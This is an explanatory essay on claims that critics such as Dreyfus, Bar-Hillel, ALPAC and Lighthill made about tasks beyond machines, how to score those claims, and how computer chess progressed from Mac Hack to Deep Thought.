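# AI capabilities that critics declared beyond machines, and what became of them

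## Who said machines could not do these things, and what did they mean by "cannot"?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things for which people need intelligence. Since the field began in the 1950s, critics have made barrier claims, which are statements that computers could not do a particular task, or could not do it in any foreseeable time. These tasks have included translating well, playing good chess, recognising speech, reasoning about everyday situations and holding an open conversation. The record of these claims bears on the continuing debate over how likely it is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, will never arrive. But the critics meant several things by "cannot", and we can learn little from the record until we separate those meanings.

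### The promises and the critics

The critics were answering forecasts that came from inside the field. Herbert Simon made the best known of them on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He and his colleague Allen Newell had helped to write some of the first programs that proved theorems, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the speech as joint work. Simon predicted that within ten years:

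1. a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
2. a digital computer would find and prove an important new theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music in which critics heard considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon added that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He had little evidence for this. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints passages in which he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". He could point to one that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that found proofs in logic, one that played decent checkers, and a computer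 in Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina.

Research on machine translation also boomed in the 1950s. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, wrote that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending three million dollars a year. Quick early progress had persuaded many of them that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought this was an illusion and gave his reasons in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960).

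The American agencies funding this work, including the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, eventually wanted advice on it. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) for them, led by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines*, appeared in 1966.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the whole field. His paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), grew out of a 1964 talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that Newell had worked with. Dreyfus quoted Simon's four predictions near the beginning, then reviewed what programs had achieved in the eight years since Simon made them.

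James Lighthill, the last of the four, was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluids. John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* notes that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, wanted an outsider's opinion before it decided on grants. Lighthill (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, gave the view of "a lay person" who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Scientists he called able and respected wrote to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000.

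### What a program was

Most of the programs that these critics examined were what people now call symbolic AI, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules explicitly and the machine manipulates them. To play a board game, such a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on, forming a branching tree. At some depth it stops and scores each position with a formula. It then works back up the tree, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best outcome. A program can prove a theorem in much the same way, with rules of logic in place of legal moves.

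The trouble is the size of the tree. If every position offers 30 moves, a program looking *d* moves ahead, counting each side's turn separately, must examine 30^*d* positions at the far end: 900 for two moves, 810,000 for four, 729 million for six. A computer thirty times faster can look exactly one move further ahead in the same time. This growth, in which each further step or fact multiplies the number of possibilities, is called the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill singled out the failure to account for it as a general cause of the field's disappointments, and he observed that it quickly cancelled the gains from faster machines. It also occurs outside games. In one of Bar-Hillel's illustrations, only four words of a twenty-word Russian sentence remain ambiguous, each with three possible English renderings, but that still leaves about eighty versions of the sentence.

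Researchers hoped to escape the explosion of possibilities with heuristics, rules of thumb that let a program skip most possibilities instead of examining them all. In chess, one might be "look at captures first." Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver used a more abstract heuristic called means-ends analysis, which finds the difference between the present situation and the goal, then chooses a step that reduces it. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* lists working backward from the goal as another. But the branch that a program skips may contain the answer. Dreyfus complained that every chess heuristic then known either threw away possibly good moves or left the explosion in place. He also reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist, which relied on heuristics, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work of logic, while a program by Hao Wang that used no heuristics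 proved all 52 in under five minutes.

Lighthill had a different objection. He called a program "heuristic" if it stored a great deal of human experience with the problem, such as a person's estimate of how close each position is to the goal. If only such programs worked, then their intelligence came largely from the programmers. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, whom Dreyfus quotes, had found the same thing in programs that recognise shapes: "No current program can generate test features of its own." A person had to decide, for example, that a crossbar matters for recognising an A. Dreyfus thought this slightly out of date because one newer program did generate and test features, but he saw only brute-force enumeration in it.

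A neural network removes much of that handwork. It is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which people adjust using examples. To teach it letters, they show it many labelled images, and after each error a procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The weights come to respond to whatever separates the letters in the examples, so nobody has to write a rule about crossbars. A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It produces text piece by piece, computing at each step the probability of every possible next piece. Developers can still combine either kind of program with search, one of the older methods, but the store of hand-written facts and rules is no longer the foundation.

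The critics knew about neural networks. Lighthill discussed them, but he classed them with computer models of the nervous system rather than with translation and speech recognition. The difficulties he and the others described were mostly with explicit rules and search.

### Three meanings of "cannot"

A timing claim is a claim that machines will not do a task within some period, and it sets no limit on what they may do later. ALPAC made a clear one when it wrote that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". Lighthill made another when he judged that the 1970s were the wrong decade in which to start building teaching machines that converse in ordinary language.

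A method claim rules out one approach and leaves others open. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and wrote that significant advances in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only existing prototype. If this covers every program a digital computer could ever run, it is much broader than a method claim. But Dreyfus granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He objected that nobody had the equations, and that solving them would take prohibitively long. His argument bears most directly on the project of breaking intelligent behaviour down into explicit, unambiguous steps. Neural networks run on digital computers, but nobody has broken their task down in that way, so whether their successes count against Dreyfus depends on whether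 one reads his claim as being about hardware or about method.

An in-principle claim is that no digital computer, or no machine of any kind, could ever do a task. Bar-Hillel made one in the appendix to his survey. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a child who looks for his toy box and finds it. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer determine that this pen is a playpen and not a writing tool. In the main text, he called fully automatic, high-quality translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

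He was not consistent, though. The same appendix begins by calling such translation a dream that will not come true "in the foreseeable future", which is only a claim about timing. In discussing the knowledge a machine would need, he allowed that one could envisage a machine making the right inferences, but objected that nobody had seriously proposed how. The lack of a proposal is a fair reason to expect a long wait, but it does little to support the word "imaginable". Seven years earlier, Bar-Hillel (1953) had said only that fully automatic, accurate translation "seems out of the question in the near future".

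Readers confuse these kinds of claim more than authors do, usually by taking a claim that machines cannot do something yet as a claim that they never will. ALPAC is the best example. The committee thought a sudden success very unlikely but said that nobody could exclude it. Its report printed a letter from Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would "some day" be feasible, and the committee wanted scientists to "press forward undaunted" for the sake of knowledge. Some at the Academy already feared that the report, "read in isolation", would end all research on computers and language, and a covering letter of July 1966 was meant to prevent this.

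Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, quoted the ALPAC report's sentence about "immediate prospect" accurately, but then suggested that the report might give the field the wilted elegance of "a pressed flower". Josselson (1971) was vaguer, crediting Bar-Hillel with the generally accepted point that high-quality automatic translation was "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible". Looking back after thirty years, Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, found that the report had ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. The public had also taken from it the message that machine translation was "hopeless", a stronger claim than the committee had made. Hutchins added that many people still repeated the "failure" of machine translation as indisputable fact.

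### How to score a barrier claim

We can settle most cases by asking what level of performance the critic specified, whether the critic attached a date or method to the claim, and whether machines now reach that level.

The standard for success needs to be set in advance, because both sides are tempted to change it afterwards. Simon's second prediction was that a computer would prove an important new theorem, and "important" was vague enough that enthusiasts could claim success early and sceptics could deny it indefinitely. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby announced that a geometry program had found a proof which the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, among the first in any geometry course, and that the "new" proof went back to Pappus, around 300 AD.

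Bar-Hillel's standard for machine translation was the average qualified human translator, who makes mistakes, and he disclaimed any "heavenly ideal of perfection." ALPAC's definition of machine translation set a lower standard, "useful" text that no person has edited, so a machine could meet it and still fall short of Bar-Hillel's.

The date and method a critic specified matter because this report judges the critic separately from the barrier. A barrier has fallen when machines do the task at the specified level, by any method. A critic who said "not within ten years" was still right if machines first did it in the eleventh, and one who said "not with hand-written rules" was still right if only neural networks managed it. Where a critic wrote "near" and gave no figure, ten years is a reasonable reading because Simon gave himself that long. The same standard applies to optimists. IBM's Deep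 Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline Simon set, so Simon was right that a machine could do it but wrong about the date.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) argue in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that impossibility claims can be assessed alongside dated forecasts, because anyone who believes such a claim expects a different future from anyone who rejects it. Their method is to extract the part of an argument that events could prove false, without exaggerating claims one dislikes or weakening those one favours. Sometimes this leaves little to test. For example, a mathematical result shows that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but a machine could still outperform every human in every situation that any human will ever meet.

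Some claims do not belong in the count because they concern what goes on inside a machine and leave open what it can do. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They point out that this does not limit the machine's performance, and they can draw from it only the much weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced systems. Dreyfus kept the two questions separate. He put aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious and asked how far one could program a computer to show simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games and reading sentences. Later in the paper he distinguished the claim that computers can simulate human behaviour from the claim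 that they can simulate how humans process information, and said that his arguments against the second did not refute the first.

Critics often combined the two claims, predicting that machines would fail at a task because they lacked some inner capacity. In a passage that ALPAC quotes, Yngve wrote that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" what they were translating. If a machine now translates adequately, either it understands the text or translation requires less understanding than Yngve supposed. The quality of its translations is enough to show that machines can do the task, but not which explanation is right.

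## What did Hubert Dreyfus place beyond digital computers?

Dreyfus argued that people use three abilities to read sentences, recognise faces and judge chess positions, and that no digital program could have these abilities. He concluded that programs would fail at any task that needs them. He first made this argument in a 1965 paper for RAND. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) repeated most of it and gave much more space to the human body.

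### Three human abilities

Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for taking account of something without attending to it. His main example is a chess player thinking aloud, whose words Simon had published. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works out that if a pawn push makes the bishop retreat, a queen check will win the rook. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that machines could do it, but he asked how the player had found the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move, which is hardly enough to check every piece and its possible defenders first.

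Simon answered that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus asked why, if the unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player breaks it off at the rook and switches to a slow, clumsy, conscious one. If the unconscious search is poor, he asked, what does the player gain by repeating the same process consciously? Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board make one area look weak or promising without the player picking any of them out, much as we are aware of a ticking clock but notice it only when it stops.

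The second ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Dreyfus's example was a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon for logic exercises, which allowed twelve rules for rewriting formulas. The programmers classed eight rules as essential because they change a formula a lot, such as the rule that turns "P or P" into "P", and the other four as inessential, such as the rule that turns "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program ignored the inessential differences, solved the simpler problem that remained, and used the solution as a plan for the original one. Dreyfus accepted that this worked, but argued that sorting the rules took insight and that people had done it before the program started. He added that nobody had even suggested how a machine might do it.

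Dreyfus's example of tolerating ambiguity is the phrase "stand near me". It can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were built. Even in context the phrase is not exact, but it is exact enough to get the result the speaker wants. People reduce ambiguity only as far as the task requires. Dreyfus thought a computer had to remove it altogether, because a program applies strict rules to data that have one definite meaning.

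These abilities work together when we recognise things that share a family resemblance but no single trait. We recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical Cézanne, if necessary through intermediate examples. Dreyfus argued that however long a list of traits someone writes, a painter could produce a new painting that resembles the others but matches none of the listed traits exactly.

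### The facts that nobody can list

Dreyfus then used a bet on a horse race to argue that these abilities were indispensable. The bettor normally looks at the horse's age, jockey and past performance. Dreyfus allowed that a machine given only those facts might do better than an average professional handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and such possibilities are endless. A machine that examined every one would never finish its calculation, and a machine that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. It also couldn't pick a few of the neglected facts at random, because it would need a list to pick from, or at least a routine for exploring every class of them. The rules of chess supply such a list, but nobody can write one for the real world.

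This assumes that a fact can affect the answer only if the program takes it up as a separate item and tests it for relevance. That was a fair description of most programs in 1965. A neural network combines many numbers at once through its weights, so hundreds of weak cues can each shift the answer slightly without the program going through them one by one. The network still cannot use a fact that its input does not contain in any form. If nobody has recorded the allergy, the network will miss it, as will a bettor who hasn't been told about it.

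His second argument is a regress. To attack an ill-defined problem, a program must determine which facts matter and which operations would help. Simon's group hoped a program could work this out if given the task of improving its own operation. Dreyfus replied that this planning program would also have to distinguish essential operations from inessential ones, so it would need a planner above it, and so on forever unless a programmer supplied the distinction by hand. He thought people avoid this regress because their needs guide them. Someone feels that something is wrong, and often learns what it was only after finding what fixes it.

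In the book, Dreyfus applied the same regress argument to contexts. A knife means one thing at dinner, another in surgery and another in a fight. A program has to identify the context before it can interpret the knife, but it can identify the context only from features of the scene, and it needs a wider context to determine which features are relevant.

The third argument is that understanding language would trap a computer in a circle. The meaning of each word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words. If the machine must make every meaning exact, it has to settle the meanings of all the words before it can settle any. Dreyfus found the same circle in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is attacking and whether a forced mate is possible, and these depend on which pieces are in danger.

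Here too the trouble comes from requiring someone to write everything down. The regress arises only if relevance enters the program as a rule, which another rule must then select. Training can avoid this, because it adjusts what a network treats as important in response to the network's errors, and nobody has to write a planner. (People still choose what counts as an error, so Dreyfus could fairly have said that human needs re-enter there.) The circle arises only if the program must settle each word's meaning before using it. A program can avoid this by making provisional guesses about all the words and revising them together.

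### Four areas of activity

Dreyfus used the three abilities to sort intelligent activity into four areas. The table below is a simplified version of his, with the 1965 numbering.

| Area | What marks it | Tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context are irrelevant | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation, response to rigid patterns | Programmable |
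| II. Non-formal | Meaning and context matter and are not explicit | Riddles, loosely structured problems, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
| III. Simple formal | Meanings are explicit and independent of context | Nim, checkers, simple combinatorial problems, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Explicit in principle, but too large to work through in practice | Chess, Go, complex combinatorial problems, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Open "to only a small extent" |

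A part of mathematics is decidable if a mechanical procedure can settle whether any given statement in it is provable. Dreyfus thought that mathematicians need intuition as well as calculation outside the decidable parts.

Dreyfus drew the table to attack the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale, with the programs of the day low on it but moving up. He argued that we can learn nothing about riddles from success with nim, and that by the optimists' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on his way to the moon. Chess is the harder case for him because it has exact rules, and he admitted that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game. But there are so many possibilities that programmers have to borrow human methods, such as judging a position at a glance, and he thought those methods relied on fringe consciousness and tolerance of ambiguity.

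The 1972 book numbers the areas differently from the paper. Area II is the simple formal group, Area III includes chess and Go, and Area IV is the non-formal group. Dreyfus's verdicts barely changed. He called the chess group "only partially programmable" and the non-formal group still "totally intractable". He also replaced checkers with tic-tac-toe in the list of simple formal games.

### What he left open

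Dreyfus did not think intelligence required anything beyond physics, and he saw no reason why people could not build a device that worked like the brain. He suggested an analogue computer, which works with continuous physical quantities, perhaps using solutions of ions whose electrical properties change as they settle. He also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who guessed that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. In Shannon's machine, "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions", and the machine as a whole works naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

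In the meantime, Dreyfus wanted people and computers to work together. He wrote that a chess player who found the interesting part of the board and had a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent". A mechanical dictionary could help a translator, and once a person had structured a problem in machine-shop scheduling or investment banking, a program could work out the details.

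Dreyfus was less definite about where the limit lay than the words "totally intractable" suggest. He wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would push the frontier, and that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near". A few pages later he set out to show that a boundary exists, "near or far off", which someone could accept while still expecting decades of progress.

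### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, where Dreyfus then taught philosophy, answered him in a memo titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Papert wrote that Dreyfus's facts were almost always wrong and that his conclusions were the same as those of Papert's maiden Aunt Agatha, who at least gave her real reasons. The memo also makes some good arguments, despite the insults.

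In his horse race example, Dreyfus counted it against the machine that it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But every person sometimes does worse than some other person, and bettors often overlook decisive facts. Papert called Dreyfus's reasoning the "superhuman human" fallacy. If intelligence means never missing anything relevant, then no digital computer or person is intelligent. I can find no answer to this objection in the 1965 text, and it defeats the horse race as a proof that machines must fall below ordinary human performance.

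He answered the circularity argument with two equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

The equations have a solution, x = 100 and y = 1, but by Dreyfus's reasoning we could not find it, since we would have to know y before we could find x, and x before we could find y. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the definition ends because the factorial of 0 is fixed at 1. A chess program could define danger in much the same way. Papert called this mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", because Dreyfus had concluded that no procedure existed from the fact that he could not think of one.

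The equations show that mutual dependence is not a barrier in itself, but they do not show how to translate a sentence, because they are already written down exactly and in 1968 nobody could describe English that exactly. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that listen to speech, see objects or read text. He also pointed out that nobody could answer the simple question of how long a computer needs to find the closest match to a given item in a large list. But he complained that Dreyfus had done nothing to identify where the difficulty lay.

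Papert answered Dreyfus's specific predictions about vision by pointing to existing programs. Dreyfus had used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which the marks at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. He wrote that a machine scanning point by point would "simply perceive the lines as equal". Papert replied that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction, because a program that looks for lines also has to look at the space around them. Dreyfus had also said that a machine could not see a drawing of a transparent cube as a solid facing first one way and then the other. Adolfo Guzman's program already interpreted whole scenes as solid objects by combining ambiguous local clues, such as places where one edge meets another to form a T. Papert thought only a trivial change would be needed for it to interpret the cube both ways.

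On family resemblance, however, Papert admitted that he could not show a machine doing what Dreyfus described. Programs that compared measurements of faces were not yet good enough to identify a wanted criminal. He replied only that Dreyfus had not defined the task and that programs with three-dimensional information would do better.

Dreyfus's distinction between checkers and chess was mistaken. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert gave the average number of legal moves as about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess. Even with 7, looking twenty moves ahead means examining about 80,000 trillion positions, which would take a computer some 2,500 years at a million positions a second. So checkers programs were not exploring all the possibilities either, and the games differed only in degree.

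This was part of a wider complaint that Dreyfus ignored quantity. His theory, Papert wrote, took account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from those of the first decade and never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also relied on early papers, many of them from a 1963 anthology, which would make any field look as though it had started well and then stalled. (By the time Papert wrote, a newer program had beaten Dreyfus at chess.)

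Papert also corrected the story of the geometry proof that Dreyfus had mocked. Ashby had credited the proof to Gelernter's program, but Gelernter never mentioned it in his papers. People at a Dartmouth summer meeting in 1956 had found the proof while following Marvin Minsky's rules for geometry by hand, before anyone had written a program.

Papert thought a project could be blocked because the task was impossible for any finite machine, nobody knew how to do it, nobody would pay for it, or too few talented people were available. Dreyfus saw the first kind of barrier. Papert thought money and people mattered most, because he expected an intelligent program to need a lot of knowledge and therefore a lot of programming. He was right that such a program would be large, but he also dismissed what he considered the opposite extreme from Dreyfus, the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence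 to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's networks typically start from random weights and organise themselves through training, so they are closer to what Papert dismissed than to what he recommended.

### Hardware or method?

Some people say that Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI and that the success of neural networks supports his case. Much of his text fits this view. His main arguments are all against relying on lists, rules or definitions that somebody has to make explicit. In his table, he wrote that people learn formal activities by rule and non-formal ones from "perspicuous examples", and neural networks also learn from examples. In the book, Dreyfus limited his target to the attempt at the time to program computers with "fully formed Athene-like intelligence", a reference to the goddess who sprang full-grown from the head of Zeus. He left open whether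 a "child computer" could learn its way to intelligence, though he suspected that learning needed the same human abilities.

Dreyfus said repeatedly that he meant digital computers. In a 1967 article that Papert quotes, he wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". In a footnote to his 1965 paper, he wrote that machines able to handle non-formal activities "could not be digital computers" and would need the flexibility Shannon had in mind. He added in his book that indeterminate human needs "cannot be simulated on a digital machine", because such a machine only passes through a series of determinate states. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote the book's preface, understood him the same way. Shannon's description fits a neural network rather well, but the networks in common use run on digital computers.

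Dreyfus argued that a digital computer simulating an analogue device would be processing information about the device's physics, not the information that the device itself processes. A defender of Dreyfus could likewise say that the chip only does arithmetic, while the network it simulates does the recognising. This defence would keep the wording of his claim but give up his forecast that progress had to wait for a different sort of computer. If a simulated network is enough, researchers already had the right sort, and needed a much bigger one and a different way of programming it.

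His later writing supports the narrower claim about method. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated neural networks as a serious rival to symbolic AI that deserved another chance, and did not reject them for running on digital machines. They doubted that networks would generalise as people do, because a network can extend its examples in many ways. To extend them as people do, it might need a brain-like structure, a human-like body, and human needs and emotions. Hubert Dreyfus still held a version of this view in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007). He favoured the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain as a dynamical system, but thought a machine would also need a detailed model of our bodies, desires and ways of moving before things could matter to it as they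 do to us.

I would therefore score two claims separately. Dreyfus's claim that hand-written facts and rules would not capture non-formal activity was a good one, and he made it when most of the field disagreed. In his verdicts, he made the broader claim that no digital computer could capture it. That claim fails if a network on a digital computer does those tasks at the human level, whatever he came to think in 1988. His later condition about bodies and needs is a third claim. Language models have neither, so their performance on ordinary language counts against it, although a defender could reply that they learn from text written by people who have both.

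## How did chess fall, and with it the other formal problems?

Dreyfus grouped chess, Go and the harder kinds of theorem proving as tasks with exact rules but too many possibilities to work through. He expected digital computers to make only a little progress on them. Chess is the best test of that forecast, because programs can play against people and anyone can count the wins.

### What the critics said about chess

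Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess." He had some evidence. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves, and the three men had rated it and two rival programs as "mediocre". Dreyfus thought nine years of work had only moved poor play from a six-by-six board to a full one. He may have been slightly out of date, since a program by a group of MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*.

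Dreyfus also argued that better scoring could take programs like Newell, Shaw and Simon's only so far. Their program scored an exchange of pieces by playing out the captures and ignoring indirect consequences, such as a defender that cannot move without exposing its king. Dreyfus thought that ignoring these consequences would make the play crude, but that including them would bring back the circularity he saw in the meaning of danger, and the program would loop and never move. Once programmers had refined their scoring that far, he wrote, the limits of such a program would be "a matter of principle". He was more cautious about the moves that programs skip. He wrote that because of them "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", but he granted that in chess this was only a practical objection.

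Eight years later, Lighthill described the state of computer chess fairly. The best programs had reached "experienced amateur standard", about that of an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. He found this discouraging after twenty-five years, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the scoring formulas. He added that learning programs were not considered applicable to chess at the time.

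Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. A program that could beat everyone, he thought, would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Of all these claims, his is the easiest to test, because a single chess-only program that beat everyone would refute it.

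### How a program looks ahead

By a common estimate, a chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program looking four moves ahead has 35^4, or about 1.5 million, lines to score. A method called alpha-beta pruning reduces this number without changing the move the program chooses.

Suppose the program is playing White and has found that one move will leave White at least a pawn ahead, whatever Black does. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it checks wins White's queen for nothing. Black may have an even better reply, but the second move is already worse than the first, so the program can drop it without looking at the other 34 replies.

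In the best case, the program must still check two groups of lines. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it needs only one good move at each of White's turns but must check all of Black's replies, which makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 lines. To show that White cannot get more, it must check all of White's moves but needs only one good answer to each, which makes 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 = 1,225 lines. One line appears in both groups, so the total is 2,449. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* (1975) that no method can settle the question with fewer.

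A program gets this full saving only if it looks at the best moves first, and it saves nothing if it looks at the worst ones first. Rules of thumb such as "look at captures first" are therefore still useful, but the program now uses them to order the moves rather than to leave some out, so a bad guess slows it down without making it miss the winning move.

Alpha-beta partly answers Dreyfus's complaint that every chess heuristic either threw away possibly good moves or left the combinatorial explosion in place. It discards only moves that cannot affect the result. The explosion remains, but in the best case a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work. With perfect pruning, looking eight moves ahead means examining about 3 million lines instead of 2.25 trillion.

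Search also deals with the loop. The program can find a forced mate by playing the moves out, so its scoring formula does not have to define danger in terms of forced mates. Many programs search past their normal depth while captures are available, and score the position only once it is quiet. The captures have to end because the pieces run out. Each question about danger refers to a later position, much as each step of Papert's factorial refers to a smaller number.

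Programmers did not have to keep refining the scoring formula, although Dreyfus had expected they would. McCarthy reported in his reply to Lighthill that programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. Newer programs often had simpler scoring formulas than the early ones.

### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

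Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and good chess player, wrote Mac Hack VI, the program that ended Dreyfus's first claim. It used fifty heuristics drawn from Greenblatt's knowledge of the game. It searched selectively, considering at most fifteen moves at each of the first two levels and nine at each of the next two. Even before alpha-beta pruning, this limited the search to at most 18,225 of the 1.5 million lines.

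In January 1967 it played five rounds of the Massachusetts Amateur Championship and scored half a point. A report from the time, reprinted in Chess for All Ages (2017), called it a beginner whose play was "extremely erratic", with a couple of pretty combinations and a very weak endgame. Its provisional rating was 1239. The Computer History Museum puts its rating that year at 1400, the level of a good high-school player.

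Dreyfus played a chess program in 1967 and lost. Papert, who says he arranged the game, admitted that he found the debating point irresistible. The American AI researchers' newsletter printed the moves, adding only Dreyfus's own words about amateur chess. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right about the wording of his claim, which others have since exaggerated. *MacHack Attack* says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but he had reported that a ten-year-old defeated one particular program. Greenblatt, in an oral history quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, remembered him making statements to the effect that computers would "never be any good for chess". Dreyfus's own game against Mac Hack was not much of a test, either. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*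 (2017), written by a chess coach, notes that Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur and suggests that even this was too generous.

But Dreyfus had also said that significant progress in this area would require a different kind of computer, and Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus's way of finding the boundary had already failed once. If it did not, because the program was not a world champion, then the boundary Dreyfus called near was above the level of most human players, and he could hardly call researchers deluded for hoping to reach ordinary human ability.

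Optimists did no better when they set dates. In 1968 McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet against it. According to *the history of computer chess part 5 levys bet*, Levy put up £500 when he was earning £895 a year, and McCarthy shared the other side with Donald Michie, a British AI researcher. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined the bet later, and the total reached £1,250.

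McCarthy was less confident by the time he answered Lighthill. He wrote that he would be disappointed to lose his £250, "though not extremely surprised". He thought master-level play would need more than better tree search. A program would have to recognise the patterns that chess players call ideas. It would also have to solve simplified versions of a position, such as how to use a passed pawn and a rook together, and apply the answers to the real position.

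The next advance came from programmers who made their search simpler. Northwestern University's programmers had become dissatisfied with the part of their chess program that picked out plausible moves. In a passage that Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* reprints, they say they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which looks at every legal move and which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Dreyfus had already noted in a 1965 footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, including in chess, the ones without were as good or better. He took this as evidence that heuristics were a dead end, but it also meant that programmers could do without them and buy faster machines.

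Levy thought no program was worth a formal challenge until 1977, when one of the Northwestern programs began to do well. He beat its successor in Toronto in 1978, by 3.5 to 1.5 according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)*, and won the bet. The next year, Levy wrote to a newsletter that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had all paid promptly.

So Levy, the sceptic, was right about the ten years but wrong about the longer term. In 1973 he had written, in a passage quoted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, that he was tempted to speculate that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that a panel of experts at a 1984 conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. By 1989 two machines from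 Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, had each beaten a grandmaster, and that year Deep Thought also beat Levy by four games to none.

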